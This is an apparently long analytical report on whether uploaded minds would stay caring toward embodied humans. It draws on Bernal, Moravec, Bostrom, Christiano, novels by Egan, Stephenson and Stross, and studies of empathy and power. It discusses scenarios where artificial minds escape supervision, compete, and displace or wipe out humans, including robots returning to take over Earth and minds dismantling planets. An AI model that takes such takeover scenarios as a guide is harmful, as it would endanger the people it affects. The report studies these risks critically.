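In 1929 the physicist J. D. Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, described people who would live in their bodies for 60 to 120 years and then have surgeons move their brains into machines. Each brain would float in a rigid cylinder with its own blood supply, its nerves connected to instruments and mechanical limbs. Bernal's people are living brains, not software, so they can't copy themselves or restore a backup. But he expected synthetic parts to replace their brain cells over time, which would bring them close to Chalmers's gradual uploads.

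Bernal thought that scientists and people who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, would change in this way and leave the rest behind. He didn't expect them to plan it. The scientists he knew felt they were serving humanity, and he thought they would be shocked by the suggestion that they were founding a new species. But their curiosity might be stronger than their humanity. He also thought that people who get what they want change and then want something new, so a series of steps that each seemed attractive could take them somewhere they would never have chosen at the start.

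Bernal thought that if both kinds of people stayed on one planet, the changed ones might have to reduce the number of ordinary people "in self-defense". If the changed ones moved into space, ordinary people could keep the Earth, perhaps as a "human zoo" so well run that its inhabitants wouldn't know they were in one. He thought his scheme, or something like it, had about an even chance of happening.

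The zoo's keepers aren't indifferent to humans, though people often use the zoo to illustrate how indifferent minds would treat us. The keepers study the inhabitants, experiment on them and regard them with "a curious reverence". A mind that gave humans no weight wouldn't bother to run a zoo. They also manage people's lives without asking them, which is tyranny as defined here.

### Moravec's retired humanity

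In his book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward to a future in which "the tide of cultural change" has swept the human race away and its artificial offspring have taken its place. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, described the earlier stages, in which robots do all the work and embodied humans vote themselves pensions out of taxes on the robot companies. The companies keep paying because humans have written the law into their software.

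Some people would want to become machines. Moravec feared that such people, powerful and unaccountable, might "routinely trample the planet, deliberately, or accidentally". He proposed that anyone who converted should give up their pension, vote and right to live on Earth, in return for enough money to set up a home in space. Voters might let them leave behind one copy, edited to prefer staying. Moravec (1999), in *Robot*, called people who upload themselves "ex humans". According to Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, these "Exes" would live in space in strange bodies, some like giant robotic bushes.

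Exile protects the people on Earth only if the exiles stay away. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview with the journalist Charles Platt, Moravec described robots whose parent company goes bankrupt and leaves them unsupervised in space. They compete, grow more intelligent, use up the matter around them and eventually spread back to Earth. He didn't think humanity would last long after that, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". These robots aren't uploads, but exiled uploads would have the same room to grow and similar reasons to compete.

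Moravec was cheerful about this because he thought the machines would take an interest in their ancestors and re-create us in simulation. He told Platt that it would be no more our extinction than a new generation of children is the extinction of their parents. But children don't usually need their parents to die, and a mind that can enjoy a perfect simulation of humans has less reason to preserve the real ones.

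His dates were wrong. He expected general-purpose robots to be working in factories and offices between 2000 and 2010. But the reasons why an upload might lose interest in humans don't depend on the dates, and they are best considered separately because an upload could resist some and give in to others.

### Speed and attention

Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, suggested that a mind running on very fast hardware might live through a subjective year in one second. If such an upload asked his embodied sister a question and she paused for two seconds, he would wait two years for her answer to begin. Her 80-year life would last about 2.5 billion years for him. Even if he thought only 1,000 times faster than she did, embodied people would barely seem to move.

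Uploads' speed is more of a threat to their habit of asking humans what they want than to their concern for them. People can care about someone who barely moves, as parents do when they sit for months beside a child in a coma. But suppose uploads running at a factor of 1,000 want to divert a river to cool their data centre, and have promised to consult the town downstream. Even if the town replies quickly, within a week, the uploads will have waited 19 subjective years. After a few such delays, considerate uploads might start guessing what the town would say, and their later copies might not even do that.

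An upload could try to stay in touch with humans by running a second copy of herself at human speed. If hardware costs are roughly proportional to speed, as Hanson thinks, the slow copy would add only 0.1% to the cost of running an upload 1,000 times faster. The slow copy could have dinner with their mother every Sunday. But the fast copy would live through 1,000 years in one outside year, and she might take no more notice of the slow one than most people take of a childhood diary. The slow copy would still love their mother but wouldn't have much influence over what the uploads do.

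Bernal imagined that linked brains could also perceive time so slowly that geological change would look like movement. A human life could pass too quickly for such a mind to notice.

### Needs that uploads no longer share

Nicole Olson's chapter *The Values and Directions of Uploaded Minds* (2014) treats uploading as a tipping point in what people value. One change it considers is that uploads could stop valuing entire classes of things. For example, an upload has no use for a kitchen, a dentist or a winter coat.

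Uploads' loss of bodily needs could hurt embodied humans, because much of the good that strangers do for each other is a by-product of looking after themselves. A man with a weak heart who votes for a better cardiac ward helps everyone else in the city who has one. Once he has uploaded, he no longer needs the ward, so it loses his vote even if he likes his old neighbours as much as ever.

Someone who no longer eats may give away his saucepans because he valued them only for cooking, but he presumably didn't value his wife only for what she did for him. Olson's point is therefore strongest for people the upload knew through some service, like the baker or the bus driver, and very weak for his friends. Nearly all embodied humans would be strangers to any given upload, though, so friendship wouldn't protect many of them.

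Uploads might also change themselves until little of their old affection was left. *Pigs in Cyberspace* describes how this could happen even if they only wanted to earn the memory and processing time they need to live in a computer network among artificial intelligences. A mind that still needs a simulated body is at a disadvantage there, like someone in a diving suit among "acrobatic dolphins". Moravec estimates that a human brain takes up less than 10¹⁵ bits, while its simulated body and surroundings take up a thousand times more, so an upload who could do without them would save nearly all of her storage.

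She first replaces the simulated body, along with the parts of her mind that interpret sight and touch, with a simpler program that gives her roughly the same experience. She is then cheaper to run but still slower than her competitors, so she buys programs from them to replace some of her innermost mental processes, and later a few more. Moravec thinks that nobody could call the resulting mind human, and that its concerns would be as remote from ours as ours are from those of bacteria.

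An upload could stop caring about people without ever deciding to. She might buy a faster way of judging contracts, for example, and not realise that her old way included imagining how the other party would feel. A careful upload could save a copy of her earlier self and ask it to approve each change, but this would take time and money, and less careful uploads wouldn't do it.

### Competition

Nick Bostrom argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that if minds that can copy and alter themselves compete without restraint, those that put all their resources into growth will come to outnumber those that spend some on anything else. In one scenario, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient modules until nobody conscious is left. Moravec described much the same process, but Bostrom sees it as a catastrophe. In another scenario, uploads remain conscious but do nothing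 except work.

Helping embodied humans would disappear in the same way if it used resources and brought nothing in return. This could happen even if no individual upload became less kind, because kind uploads would make up a shrinking share of the population.

A commenter in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, imagines that 99 percent of people make one copy of themselves a year, while the other 1 percent also make an extra copy every ten years. The commenter says that the 1 percent will eventually far outnumber the rest.

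If the majority doubles every year and the minority multiplies by about 2.1, the minority gains 5 percent a year on the majority and needs about 94 years to catch up. By then a starting population of one million would have grown to about 4 × 10³⁴ uploads. If each needed one gram of hardware, together they would weigh as much as 20 Suns. The uploads would almost certainly run out of material before the minority caught up.

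### What a small cost of kindness does over many doublings

The same kind of calculation can show how much kindness competition would allow. The arithmetic here is this report's own and is not Bostrom's. Suppose that helping humans reduces an upload's rate of growth by a fraction *c*. Each time the uploads who don't help double in number, the helpers manage only 1 − *c* of a doubling. After the others have doubled *n* times,

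helpers per non-helper = starting ratio × 2^(−*cn*)

If helping humans slows growth by 1 percent, the ratio of helpers to other uploads halves after 100 doublings. But growth has to stop somewhere, and going from one mind to 10⁸⁰, about the number of atoms in the observable universe, takes about 266 doublings. If the two groups start out equal, there are then still about 16 helpers for every 100 others.

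| Growth given up to help humans | Helpers per 100 others after 100 doublings | Helpers per 100 others after 266 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93 | 83 |
| 1% | 50 | 16 |
| 5% | 3 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.000001 |

Kindness toward humans could survive competition if it slowed the helpers' growth by 1 percent, but not if it slowed it by 10 percent. A society that used all of the Sun's light would give up less than a billionth of its energy by leaving the Earth its sunlight, so competition would hardly affect that kind of help. Helping would take a much larger share of resources while uploads and humans still shared one planet, but the damage would be limited if that period were short. Helpers who gave up 30 percent of their growth for the first ten doublings, and almost nothing afterwards, would end up three doublings behind. There would then be one helper for every eight non-helpers,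 which is plenty to look after the Earth if the others let them.

The danger returns if uploads keep replacing one another after growth has ended. Suppose all the hardware is in use, and the helpers lose another 1 percent relative to the others in each round of replacement. After 1,000 rounds, the 16 helpers per 100 would have fallen to about seven per million. If uploads reassigned their hardware every day, this would take less than three years. An upload who owned her computer outright could opt out and keep helping humans as long as nobody took the computer from her. Bostrom thought that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent the loss, but an authority strong enough to control how every mind copies itself could also rule embodied humans.

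Competition acts on how uploads use their resources, whatever they feel. Sympathy that uses no resources can therefore survive indefinitely, and kindness may sometimes be an advantage. Another commenter in *Superintelligence 18* argues that ethical values such as fairness help people coordinate, so competition tends to favour them. This is plausible for uploads who trade with each other. Embodied humans would also benefit while they owned the power stations. Once humans had nothing to offer, these values would help them only if uploads judged potential business partners partly by how they treated the helpless.

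### Competing now and giving later

In *Why might the future be good?*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replies that altruists can delay their giving. A patient altruist can work, save and copy herself exactly as a selfish competitor would, then spend her fortune on others once the competition is over. Her *c* is zero during the growth period, so she doesn't fall behind. She might even grow faster than selfish rivals who want to enjoy their wealth immediately.

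This is a good answer to the worry that altruism will die out, but it is less reassuring for embodied humans, who can't wait that long. If uploads take a farmer's land this year, a generous gift after 266 doublings will not help him. A patient altruist who behaved like everyone else would also flood his valley if that were profitable.

She would have to make an exception for losses that no later gift could repair, most clearly human extinction. Keeping people alive and the planet habitable might take so few of her resources that she could still compete. She would find it harder to rule out moving a town and compensating its residents later, because she could tell herself that the money would do far more good in a thousand years.

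She might also never get around to giving. By the time competition slowed, she could have spent thousands of subjective years acting like a selfish investor, and other people would have no evidence that she wasn't one. She could guard against this by saving a copy of herself at the start and arranging for it to wake up and spend the money.

### The matter and energy that humans use

Even without rivals, uploads might begrudge humans the resources they use, because uploads could use those resources for something else. On Moravec's assumption that 100 atoms could store one bit, an uploaded person with a simulated body and surroundings would need about 10²⁰ atoms. A living human body contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, enough to store 70 million such people.

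Human bodies would be a poor source of atoms, though, since all eight billion together make up less than one part in ten trillion of the Earth's mass. Uploads would give up far more resources by preserving the conditions humans need, such as farmland, breathable air and a mild climate, than by sparing their bodies.

Climate could be the first of these to go, because computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. If uploads living on Earth used nuclear reactors and released heat equal to another 5 percent of that, the planet would warm by about 3°C, before counting any knock-on effects. That much heat is roughly 300 times the power humanity uses today. An upload economy that began at today's power use would reach that level in a little over eight doublings, or six months if it doubled every three weeks, though nobody is likely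 to build reactors so quickly. The warming might affect the uploads only by raising the cost of cooling their computers.

In *What will happen to humanity after we upload our brains?*, Newitz and Dvorsky disagree about whether uploads would limit their own expansion. Dvorsky expects them to have an "insatiable need for computational power" and to turn more and more matter into computers. Newitz replies that Dvorsky makes superintelligent minds sound like five-year-olds. Newitz argues that minds that clever would know their expansion could destroy other living things, and that an ethical upload would restrain its growth.

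Newitz is surely right that uploads would understand the harm, but they could understand it and still not mind causing it, which is what people who expect indifferent uploads predict. Dvorsky also suggests that uploads might expand because they had concluded that the morally best thing anyone can do is create as many worthwhile lives as possible. These uploads would have weighed human interests and found them smaller than their own. Whether they could be right depends on how much more well-being uploads get from the same resources than humans do.

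Dvorsky takes some comfort from the fact that astronomers have found no sign of anyone rebuilding the galaxy, which may mean that advanced civilisations limit themselves. But a galaxy with no advanced civilisations would look the same, so this is weak evidence of restraint.

### Withdrawal and displacement

Uploads who don't care about humans could move into space or live quietly on their own hardware, leaving embodied humans as safe as they were before. With exactly the same attitude, they could instead displace humans by taking the land or energy humans need to survive, or by making the climate unlivable for them. Indifferent uploads would leave humans alone only if displacing them took more effort than the uploads' gains would justify.

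Speed and changed needs tend to make uploads withdraw from humans. An upload who finds humans unbearably slow and has no use for farmland has little reason to go near them. Competition and opportunity cost tend to make uploads displace humans, because uploads who want more than they have would find even a small gain worth taking from people who can't resist.

Embodied humans could therefore make themselves safer by becoming harder to displace or by making other places more attractive. Moravec thought the law-abiding robot companies might have to organise a planetary defence against whatever was growing in the solar system. Bernal expected cold, empty space to suit machine minds better than a warm, dense atmosphere, and they would also not need water for cooling there. But the first uploads will run on computers that humans built on Earth, so they could cause a good deal of displacement before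 any of them can leave.

Withdrawal may also be temporary. Suppose uploads leave in every direction at the speed of light, the fastest expansion possible. The volume of space they can reach grows with the cube of the time since they left, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. After 77 years, the next doubling takes 20 years. If their population also doubles every 20 years, from then on it grows faster than the space they can reach, and they have a reason to go back for anything they left behind. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18* asks whether rich embodied humans could leave instead and settle a far corner of the universe, and how long it would be before the uploads caught up. If the uploads kept growing, leaving would only delay their arrival.

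Uploads could do a lot of damage just by leaving for good. In the long retirement Moravec imagines, embodied humans live off companies they no longer know how to run. If uploads were doing the work and all lost interest in the same month, water plants and hospitals could fail within days. People would be much safer if they had kept the skills and machines to feed themselves, but after a century of comfortable pensions, few would see a reason to keep them.

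## Stories of uploads who withdraw from humans or displace them

The uploads in Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994) turn away from embodied humans and do them no harm. In Neal Stephenson's *Fall; or, Dodge in Hell* (2019), the uploads forget that the living exist, while the living spend more and more of their wealth on running them. But in Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), minds descended partly from uploads take the inner planets apart, and people who are still recognisably human flee to Saturn. The causes are fear in Egan's novel, forgetting in Stephenson's and competition in Stross's, and a kind upload could resist some of these better than others.

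### *Permutation City* and the Copies who can't afford to think

Egan calls his uploads Copies. They grew out of whole-body medical simulations, according to a passage quoted on BookWyrm's *Permutation City* page, so a Copy still has a simulated body with eyes and nerves. Copies think more slowly than people, whereas most writers on uploading expect uploads to think faster. The blog Strata of the World (2018) explains that the richest Copies run on private computers paid for and managed by a trust fund. Others buy computing power on a global market, and the poorest live in virtual slums and run only when the price is lowest. The poorest run tens or hundreds of times slower than the outside world, which makes them useless for most jobs, so they can't earn the money to run faster.

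If hardware costs are proportional to speed, a Copy's speed depends on two sums of money:

speed-up factor = income per outside hour ÷ cost of one hour at human speed

At the lowest price in the 2026 memo, $20,000 an hour, a Copy whose trust fund pays her $200 an hour, or about $1.75 million a year, runs at a hundredth of human speed. She gets less than five minutes of thought in an eight-hour working day. An hour's visit from her daughter lasts 36 seconds for her, and ten years of her daughter's life pass in about five weeks. If other customers bid the price up to $40,000, the visit shrinks to 18 seconds, whether or not those customers know she exists.

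The first uploads may be more like Egan's Copies than the very fast minds Moravec imagined. The Fudan simulation of 2024 ran 120 times slower than a brain, which is within the range of speeds Egan gave his Copies.

Some of the poorer Copies belong to a movement called Solipsist Nation, which tries to reject the outside world. A solipsist believes that only his own mind exists, but the movement's attitude makes sense without that belief. It resembles the teaching of Epictetus, a Stoic philosopher born into slavery, who told his students to care only about what was in their power. A poor Copy can't hold a job or keep the price of computing down, but he can decide how to live inside his own simulation. If he keeps caring about the outside world, he will mostly feel fear and disappointment.

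His surroundings also make the attitude easier to adopt. On his website, Egan describes a computer that works out only what a Copy needs to see. It traces light rays backwards from the cells of his simulated retinas, and calculates much more detail at the centre of his vision than at the edges. A Copy's room therefore depends on his attention. But the computer is in a building that exists whether or not he pays attention to it, and someone there could switch him off.

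According to the fear argument for tyranny, uploads who could be switched off might strike first. Copies also fear being switched off, but they are too slow and poor to strike, so some try to stop thinking about the danger.

Paul Durham, the protagonist of *Permutation City*, has a more drastic solution, a simulated city that he expects to carry on without a computer once he has started it. He bases this on the novel's "dust theory", which holds that a mind is a pattern, and that it makes no difference how widely its parts are scattered across space and time. According to Danny Reviews' *Permutation City*, he plans to run the city for just a few minutes, from a starting state that no earlier state of the program could have produced. He also persuades Maria Deluca, a programmer he has hired, to become a Copy and join him, according to EBSCO's *Permutation City by Greg Egan*.

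If Durham is right, the Copies' departure is as harmless as a withdrawal could be, because they will never again need electricity from the outside world. But if scattered dust can continue any pattern, it presumably contains his city whether or not he runs the program. A Copy would stake her life on his plan only if she had very little trust in the outside world.

But embodied humans are safe from Solipsist Nation because its members are weak, and that could change. If computing became 1,000 times cheaper, the Copy with $200 an hour would run at ten times human speed. She might get back in touch with her daughter, since she had stopped caring only to spare herself pain. The citizens of Egan's later *Diaspora*, who have secure hardware of their own, go out to help embodied humans. But after years of training herself to ignore the outside world, the Copy might also use a town's river to cool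 her new computers without considering the effect on the town.

### *Fall; or, Dodge in Hell* and the cost of the dead

In the novel *Fall; Or, Dodge in Hell*, Richard "Dodge" Forthrast, the rich founder of a games company, is left brain-dead when a routine medical procedure goes wrong. His will requires a company run by the entrepreneur Elmo Shepherd to scan and preserve his brain, and decades later his grandniece Sophia works out how to turn it on, according to Publishers Weekly. Dodge becomes a kind of god, alone in a digital world called Bitworld.

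He builds this world from very faint memories of the old one. Shortly before his death, he had admired a leaf and given it to Sophia, according to Brett Milam's 2021 review. Other dead people join him in growing numbers. They may have only vague ideas of who they used to be, depending on how good the technology was when they were scanned, according to Kirkus Reviews.

An upload who doesn't remember having a sister can't worry about her. He might be as kind as ever if somebody told him about her, because he never decided that she didn't matter. Affection can survive memory loss in living people. The British musician Clive Wearing lost most of his memories to a brain infection in 1985, but he still greeted his wife with delight. Wearing could see his wife, however, while an upload in Bitworld has no living people around him.

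Stephenson's uploaded dead forget their families, which could happen if a company started scanning customers before it could preserve their memories. A company could plausibly start that early, because dying customers can't wait for a better scanner. But these uploads are poor copies, so they aren't evidence that a good copy would forget its family.

Meanwhile the living find a way to watch Bitworld and become obsessed with it. Stephenson compares them to ghosts haunting the dead. The living also put more and more of their economy into the computers that run Bitworld.

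The uploads didn't choose their share of the world's wealth and don't notice it. *Amy Goldschlager Reviews Fall; or, Dodge in Hell Audiobook by Neal Stephenson* (Goldschlager, 2019) describes how Dodge asked only for a scan, in a clause that seems to have been forgotten until his death and that took effect after legal challenges. Sophia chose to activate the scan. After that, other people chose to be scanned because they hoped to go on living. Each of these choices is understandable, but none required anyone to decide how much of the world's wealth the dead should get.

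The cost builds up because the dead never leave. Suppose the living population stays the same size, one person in 80 dies each year, and everyone who dies becomes an upload. Let *k* be the cost of running one upload, as a fraction of what a living person produces. After *t* years,

share of output spent on the dead = *k* × *t* / 80

If *k* is 5 percent, the dead use 5 percent of all output after 80 years and half of it after 800. Their share would grow more slowly if computers became cheaper, and faster if people stayed at home watching Bitworld and had fewer children.

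A voter who expects to be scanned soon has a good reason to vote for more computers. A young woman who never wants to be scanned still has to pay for them, and her local hospital may lose out. The uploads make her worse off, but blaming them would be like blaming a coma patient for taking up a bed. Living people made the decision when they outvoted her. They could change their minds later, but by then switching off the computers would kill their own parents and grandparents.

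The uploads might agree to a cheaper arrangement if they knew about the problem. If someone told a dead grandmother that she had grandchildren, and that they were going without a hospital to pay for her simulated garden, she might ask to run at a tenth of her speed, for roughly a tenth of the price. She wouldn't feel the difference, because her garden would slow down with her.

### *Accelerando* and the Vile Offspring

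*Accelerando* follows three generations of one family through a singularity, meaning runaway growth in machine intelligence. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction entry "Stross, Charles" calls it science fiction's fullest attempt yet to depict what such an event would do to human life.

Uploads do badly in Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*. Sirhan, the grandson of the inventor Manfred Macx, explains that the early ones copied themselves repeatedly in the hope of an economic boom. But they were still human, and the value of their work kept falling. Companies and group minds had moved to Economics 2.0, a more efficient system of exchange that ordinary minds couldn't understand. An upload could add extensions to take part, but they would turn her stream of consciousness into a log of bids and requests between pieces of software. A guide for new arrivals on Saturn calls this "dehumanizing cognitive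 surgery".

Manfred's former wife, Pamela, names the minds that came out of this economy the "Vile Offspring". Enthusiasts had called them "mind children", which is also the title of Moravec's book. She remembers people starving among plenty and being converted by force, and compares this to ethnic cleansing.

By the late twenty-first century, the Offspring have turned Mercury, Venus, Mars and the asteroids into shells of tiny computers around the Sun. Most embodied humans still live on Earth, where the unfinished shells darken the sky and plants are dying for lack of light. A few million people have reached floating cities in the clouds of Saturn. The Offspring evidently didn't care enough about humans to leave even a small gap for sunlight to reach the Earth.

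They also want the planet itself. The energy needed to pull a planet of mass *M* and radius *R* completely apart is roughly

*E* = 3*GM*² / 5*R*

where *G* is the gravitational constant. With all the Sun's light, taking the Earth apart would need about a week's worth of energy, while Jupiter would need about 170 years' worth. (Stross also has Jupiter take centuries.) Jupiter has far more matter, but each kilogram of it costs almost 30 times as much energy to remove. Minds that want the cheapest matter first would therefore take the Earth long before they had finished Jupiter. Sparing it would cost them about half of the matter in the rocky planets.

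### Whether the Offspring are still uploads

Stross gives differing accounts of where the Offspring came from. In the guide for new arrivals, they come from an advanced society that learned to turn human minds into software and to create new minds. Gianni Vittoria, a former politician, says that posthumans were "never really human to begin with". Kirkus Reviews describes the minds that convert matter around a star as microscopic artificial intelligences. The narrator says the latest generation is less openly hostile to humans than earlier ones but much more alien.

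Some of the Offspring may be descended from uploaded people. Nothing suggests that any of them is still a copy of one particular person, so they are no longer uploads.

Many of the people the Offspring displace have been uploads. Manfred's daughter, Amber, lived as software on a starship the size of a drinks can before she returned to a body on Saturn, where she runs for office on a plan to evacuate everyone. Manfred spent years with his mind spread across a flock of pigeons. Amber and Manfred differ from the Offspring in that they never gave up being human in order to compete. The novel therefore gives little support to the claim that uploads would drive out embodied humans, and more to the worry that an economy of uploads could produce something that drives out both.

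The Offspring's indifference is also partly a guess. Amber thinks they may not care about humans or even remember that humans exist. Yet they, or some process within them, use a great deal of computing power to reconstruct dead people from historical records and send them to Saturn, where eventually about one person arrives every second. The guide lists historical study, entertainment, revenge and economic forgery as possible purposes. Moravec took comfort in the thought that machines would re-create us in simulation, but Stross's refugees have to house the re-created people and wonder whether the arrivals are a weapon.

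Amber's circle suspects that the newcomers are something like antibodies, which the Offspring produce without thinking, and will split the refugees into factions that kill each other. Stross compares humans beside the Offspring to tapeworms inside a person, whose immune system can attack them while she thinks about something else. If the suspicion is right, the refugees can't protect themselves by changing the Offspring's opinion of them, because the Offspring may not have one.

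The most helpful uploads in the book are lobsters. Researchers scan them one neuron at a time, and after they escape, Manfred arranges a colony for them on a comet. Decades later one of them, now a starship three kilometres long, is ready to carry backups of the refugees to safety. The lobsters may be grateful, or they may expect something in return. They are able to help because they left early and stayed out of the competition near the Sun.

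### Which causes a kind upload could resist

A kind upload could resist the fear that isolates Egan's Copies, though it would be hard. Prisoners keep writing to their families despite having little control over their own lives. Embodied humans could make resisting much easier by guaranteeing her enough computing power to talk with them. She would then have less reason to ignore people outside, and could see that caring about them sometimes did some good.

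Once she had forgotten, she wouldn't know that anything was missing, so she would have to take precautions before the scan, such as leaving letters to herself and asking her family to promise not to run a copy that failed to recognise them. Her family would have to keep that promise even if the only copy was a cheerful stranger who wanted to go on living.

Competition is different because an upload could resist it completely and still fail to protect anyone. She could refuse the surgery that Economics 2.0 requires and keep all her affection for humans, as Amber does. The minds that accepted the surgery would still take the planets, and she would become a refugee alongside the people she cared about.

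Manfred doubts that running away would solve the problem for long. The refugees will take the ability to start the same growth again wherever they settle, and he thinks that removing it would make them no longer human. On Saturn they have banned setting up limited liability companies, apparently because companies helped cause the disaster, but the ban can't stop the Offspring, who don't live under Saturn's laws.

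## Whether a copied mind would keep its feeling for other people

Amber keeps her affection for humans in *Accelerando* because Stross wrote her that way. A real upload's feeling for others would depend on how well the copying went, whether the upload still had some kind of body, how much power it got, who the original person was, and how it changed over a very long life. Nobody has observed an upload, so the evidence comes from living people who have lost or gained something that an upload might also lose or gain.

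People use "empathy" to mean sharing another person's distress, working out what that person is thinking, or wanting things to go well for them. A good con man is skilled at working out what people think, but embodied humans would need uploads to want things to go well for humans. That is closer to sympathy, and few of the relevant studies measure it directly.

### Errors in the copy

Microscopists have to kill the tissue around a synapse to see it clearly, so they can't look at the same synapse later to see how it changed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives this as a basic reason why scientists know so little about how brains learn. People building an emulation might therefore use machine learning to fill the gap, adjusting the parts they don't understand until the emulation works.

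The forum essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that this would make the copy more capable without making it more human. It is fairly easy to score a program on whether it solved a problem, but much harder to score it on whether it did so as the original person would have, or for her reasons. The essay describes a copy that behaves just like a human for half a minute and then slowly becomes more alien as its inhuman way of learning takes over. If Ruth's sister interviewed such a copy of Ruth for an hour, she might be satisfied with it, yet find a year later that it had become a stranger to her.

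A commenter on the same essay suggests that sympathy might be harder to copy than intelligence. The commenter thinks the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, runs roughly the same learning process throughout, so understanding one patch helps with understanding the rest. But innate drives, including whatever makes people compassionate, depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons that each do something different. Researchers characterise about ten of these groups a year. If there are 3,000, the work will take 300 years at that pace, so the commenter wants much faster brain mapping.

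Nobody would need to understand the compassion circuits to emulate them, though, because a good enough scan would include them along with everything else. But technicians who didn't know which neurons produce compassion would have trouble noticing if they had copied those neurons badly.

The 2026 memo's prediction that a slightly faulty copy would stay coherent but change in personality rests on evidence from living people. People who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, while small chemical changes can alter emotion and personality. Antidepressants change how people process emotion, for example, and a single altered amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. This evidence doesn't show how a faulty copy's feelings would change. A fault could make an upload weepy and anxious as easily as cold. The machine-learning argument is more worrying because it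 implies that the change would be toward whatever the builders rewarded.

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) add that a copy can go wrong even without such faults if its experiences differ from the original's. They compare the copy and the original to identical twins, who share their genes but can lead very different lives.

The memo also suggests that most of the differences between people lie in their wiring, while the rules for how synapses change are largely common to everyone. Scientists could then work out the rules once and reuse them, which would make emulation easier but would also put any mistake in the rules into every upload. The hope that 1,000 different uploads could correct one another assumes that they have different faults, and it would fail if they had all lost some of their sympathy in the same way.

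### Life without a body

In 1884 the psychologist William James proposed that an emotion is mostly the feeling of what one's body is doing. On his view, a person without a pounding heart or tense muscles could recognize danger but would not feel afraid. If he was right, an upload without a body might know that a flood had drowned a town and feel very little about it.

Spinal cord injuries offer a partial test of whether sympathy depends on the body, because they cut off much of the sensation from below the injury. In 1966 George Hohmann, a psychologist who was himself paraplegic, interviewed 25 men with such injuries. They reported less fear and anger than before, and the loss was greater in men injured higher up the spine. But they also reported becoming more sentimental, which is the closest Hohmann came to measuring sympathy, with more tears and lumps in the throat at films and partings.

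Later studies have mostly failed to confirm the emotional losses Hohmann reported. In 1988 Kathleen Chwalisz and colleagues compared 18 people who had spinal injuries with two other groups and found that the injured people's emotions were about as intense. Pilar Cobos and colleagues found no general loss in 2002, when they compared 19 injured people with 19 uninjured ones. Hohmann had relied on men's memories of how they felt before they were hurt, and people often become calmer with age anyway. All three studies were small. Their subjects also still had faces, hormones and nerves that run from the heart to the brain without passing through the spinal cord, so an upload could be far more bodiless than any of them.

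Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, has clearer effects. The neurologist Antonio Damasio thinks this region uses bodily reactions to mark choices as good or bad. Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) gave 50 imaginary scenarios to six people with damage to both sides of this region, 12 people with damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people. The first group answered much like the others when a choice involved no direct personal harm, but they were more willing to approve of killing one person with their own hands to save several others. A group in Italy reported a similar result in seven patients the same year.

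Approving of such a sacrifice doesn't prove that someone lacks sympathy, since they may be thinking of the people it would save. But Koenigs's patients did show unusually little compassion, shame or guilt in daily life. They were missing brain tissue that a good scan of a healthy brain would copy, so the study is better evidence about a scan that garbles one region than about a healthy brain without a body.

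Experiments with painkillers suggest that an upload that never felt pain might feel less for other people. Dominik Mischkowski and colleagues (2016) gave students either 1,000 milligrams of paracetamol or a placebo in two double-blind experiments, with 80 and 114 participants. Those who took the drug rated other people's pain as less severe and felt less for them. The drug also made loud bursts of noise less unpleasant, which partly explained why participants felt less for others who were to hear the noise. Markus Rütgen and colleagues (2015) had tested the same idea in another way, by giving some of their 102 participants a fake painkiller. Believing in the pill was enough to reduce both their own pain and their empathy. Neither team measured whether people would do less to help.

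The effect of one tablet may also be a poor guide to the effect of a permanent loss. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied 12 people who were born unable to feel pain. They underestimated the pain in videos of injuries when they couldn't see or hear the victim's reaction, but they recognised pain in faces about as well as other people did. They had apparently learned to care about something they had never felt, and an upload would also have the advantage of remembering it.

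The simplest reply to all these worries is that an upload could have a simulated body. Mineault and colleagues already describe a proposal to train models on recordings of both brain activity and behaviour, and then run them in bodies inside virtual environments. When the simulated heart pounded, the upload's brain would receive the usual signals. Losing the body is therefore a danger mainly for uploads who can't afford a good simulation or choose to do without one.

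Many uploaded minds would at least change their capacity for pain. Hardly anyone would keep toothache if they could switch it off, and some would presumably switch off all pain permanently. The painkiller studies suggest that this could weaken their feeling for people who can't switch it off. How much is unclear, because the drug study lasted only an afternoon and people born without pain seem to feel for others fairly well.

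### Experiments on power

The best-known worry about powerful uploads is that power corrupts. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), tested this with real money. They describe a leader who chooses how much to take, *x*, when the accepted norm allows only *n*. Her satisfaction is

*U* = *L* + *lx* − *θ* × max(*x* − *n*, 0)

where *L* is the money she starts with, *l* is what she gains from each unit she takes, and *θ* is how bad she feels about each unit beyond the norm. She will break the norm if *l* is greater than *θ*. The hypothesis is that *θ* falls as power grows, so that a powerful person feels less bad about taking the same amount.

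The first experiment involved 478 students at a Swiss business school, 162 of whom were randomly assigned to be leaders. Each leader had one or three followers and three or four options for dividing the money. Some options gave the leader more money but cost the followers more than the leader gained. Leaders with one follower and three options had a 39 percent chance of making a selfish choice, compared with 78 percent for leaders with three followers and four options.

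The second experiment used 240 students, 168 of whom led a group for 15 rounds. Beforehand, the students said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3 percent named the selfish option. The experimenters then gave 72 of the leaders more power as the game went on. Among leaders who hadn't endorsed the selfish option, 47 percent of those with little power never took it in the later rounds, compared with 19 percent of those with more. Students who scored high on honesty started out less selfish, but power affected them as much as it affected the others. Power had a stronger effect on leaders with high testosterone, though this finding comes from a single sample.

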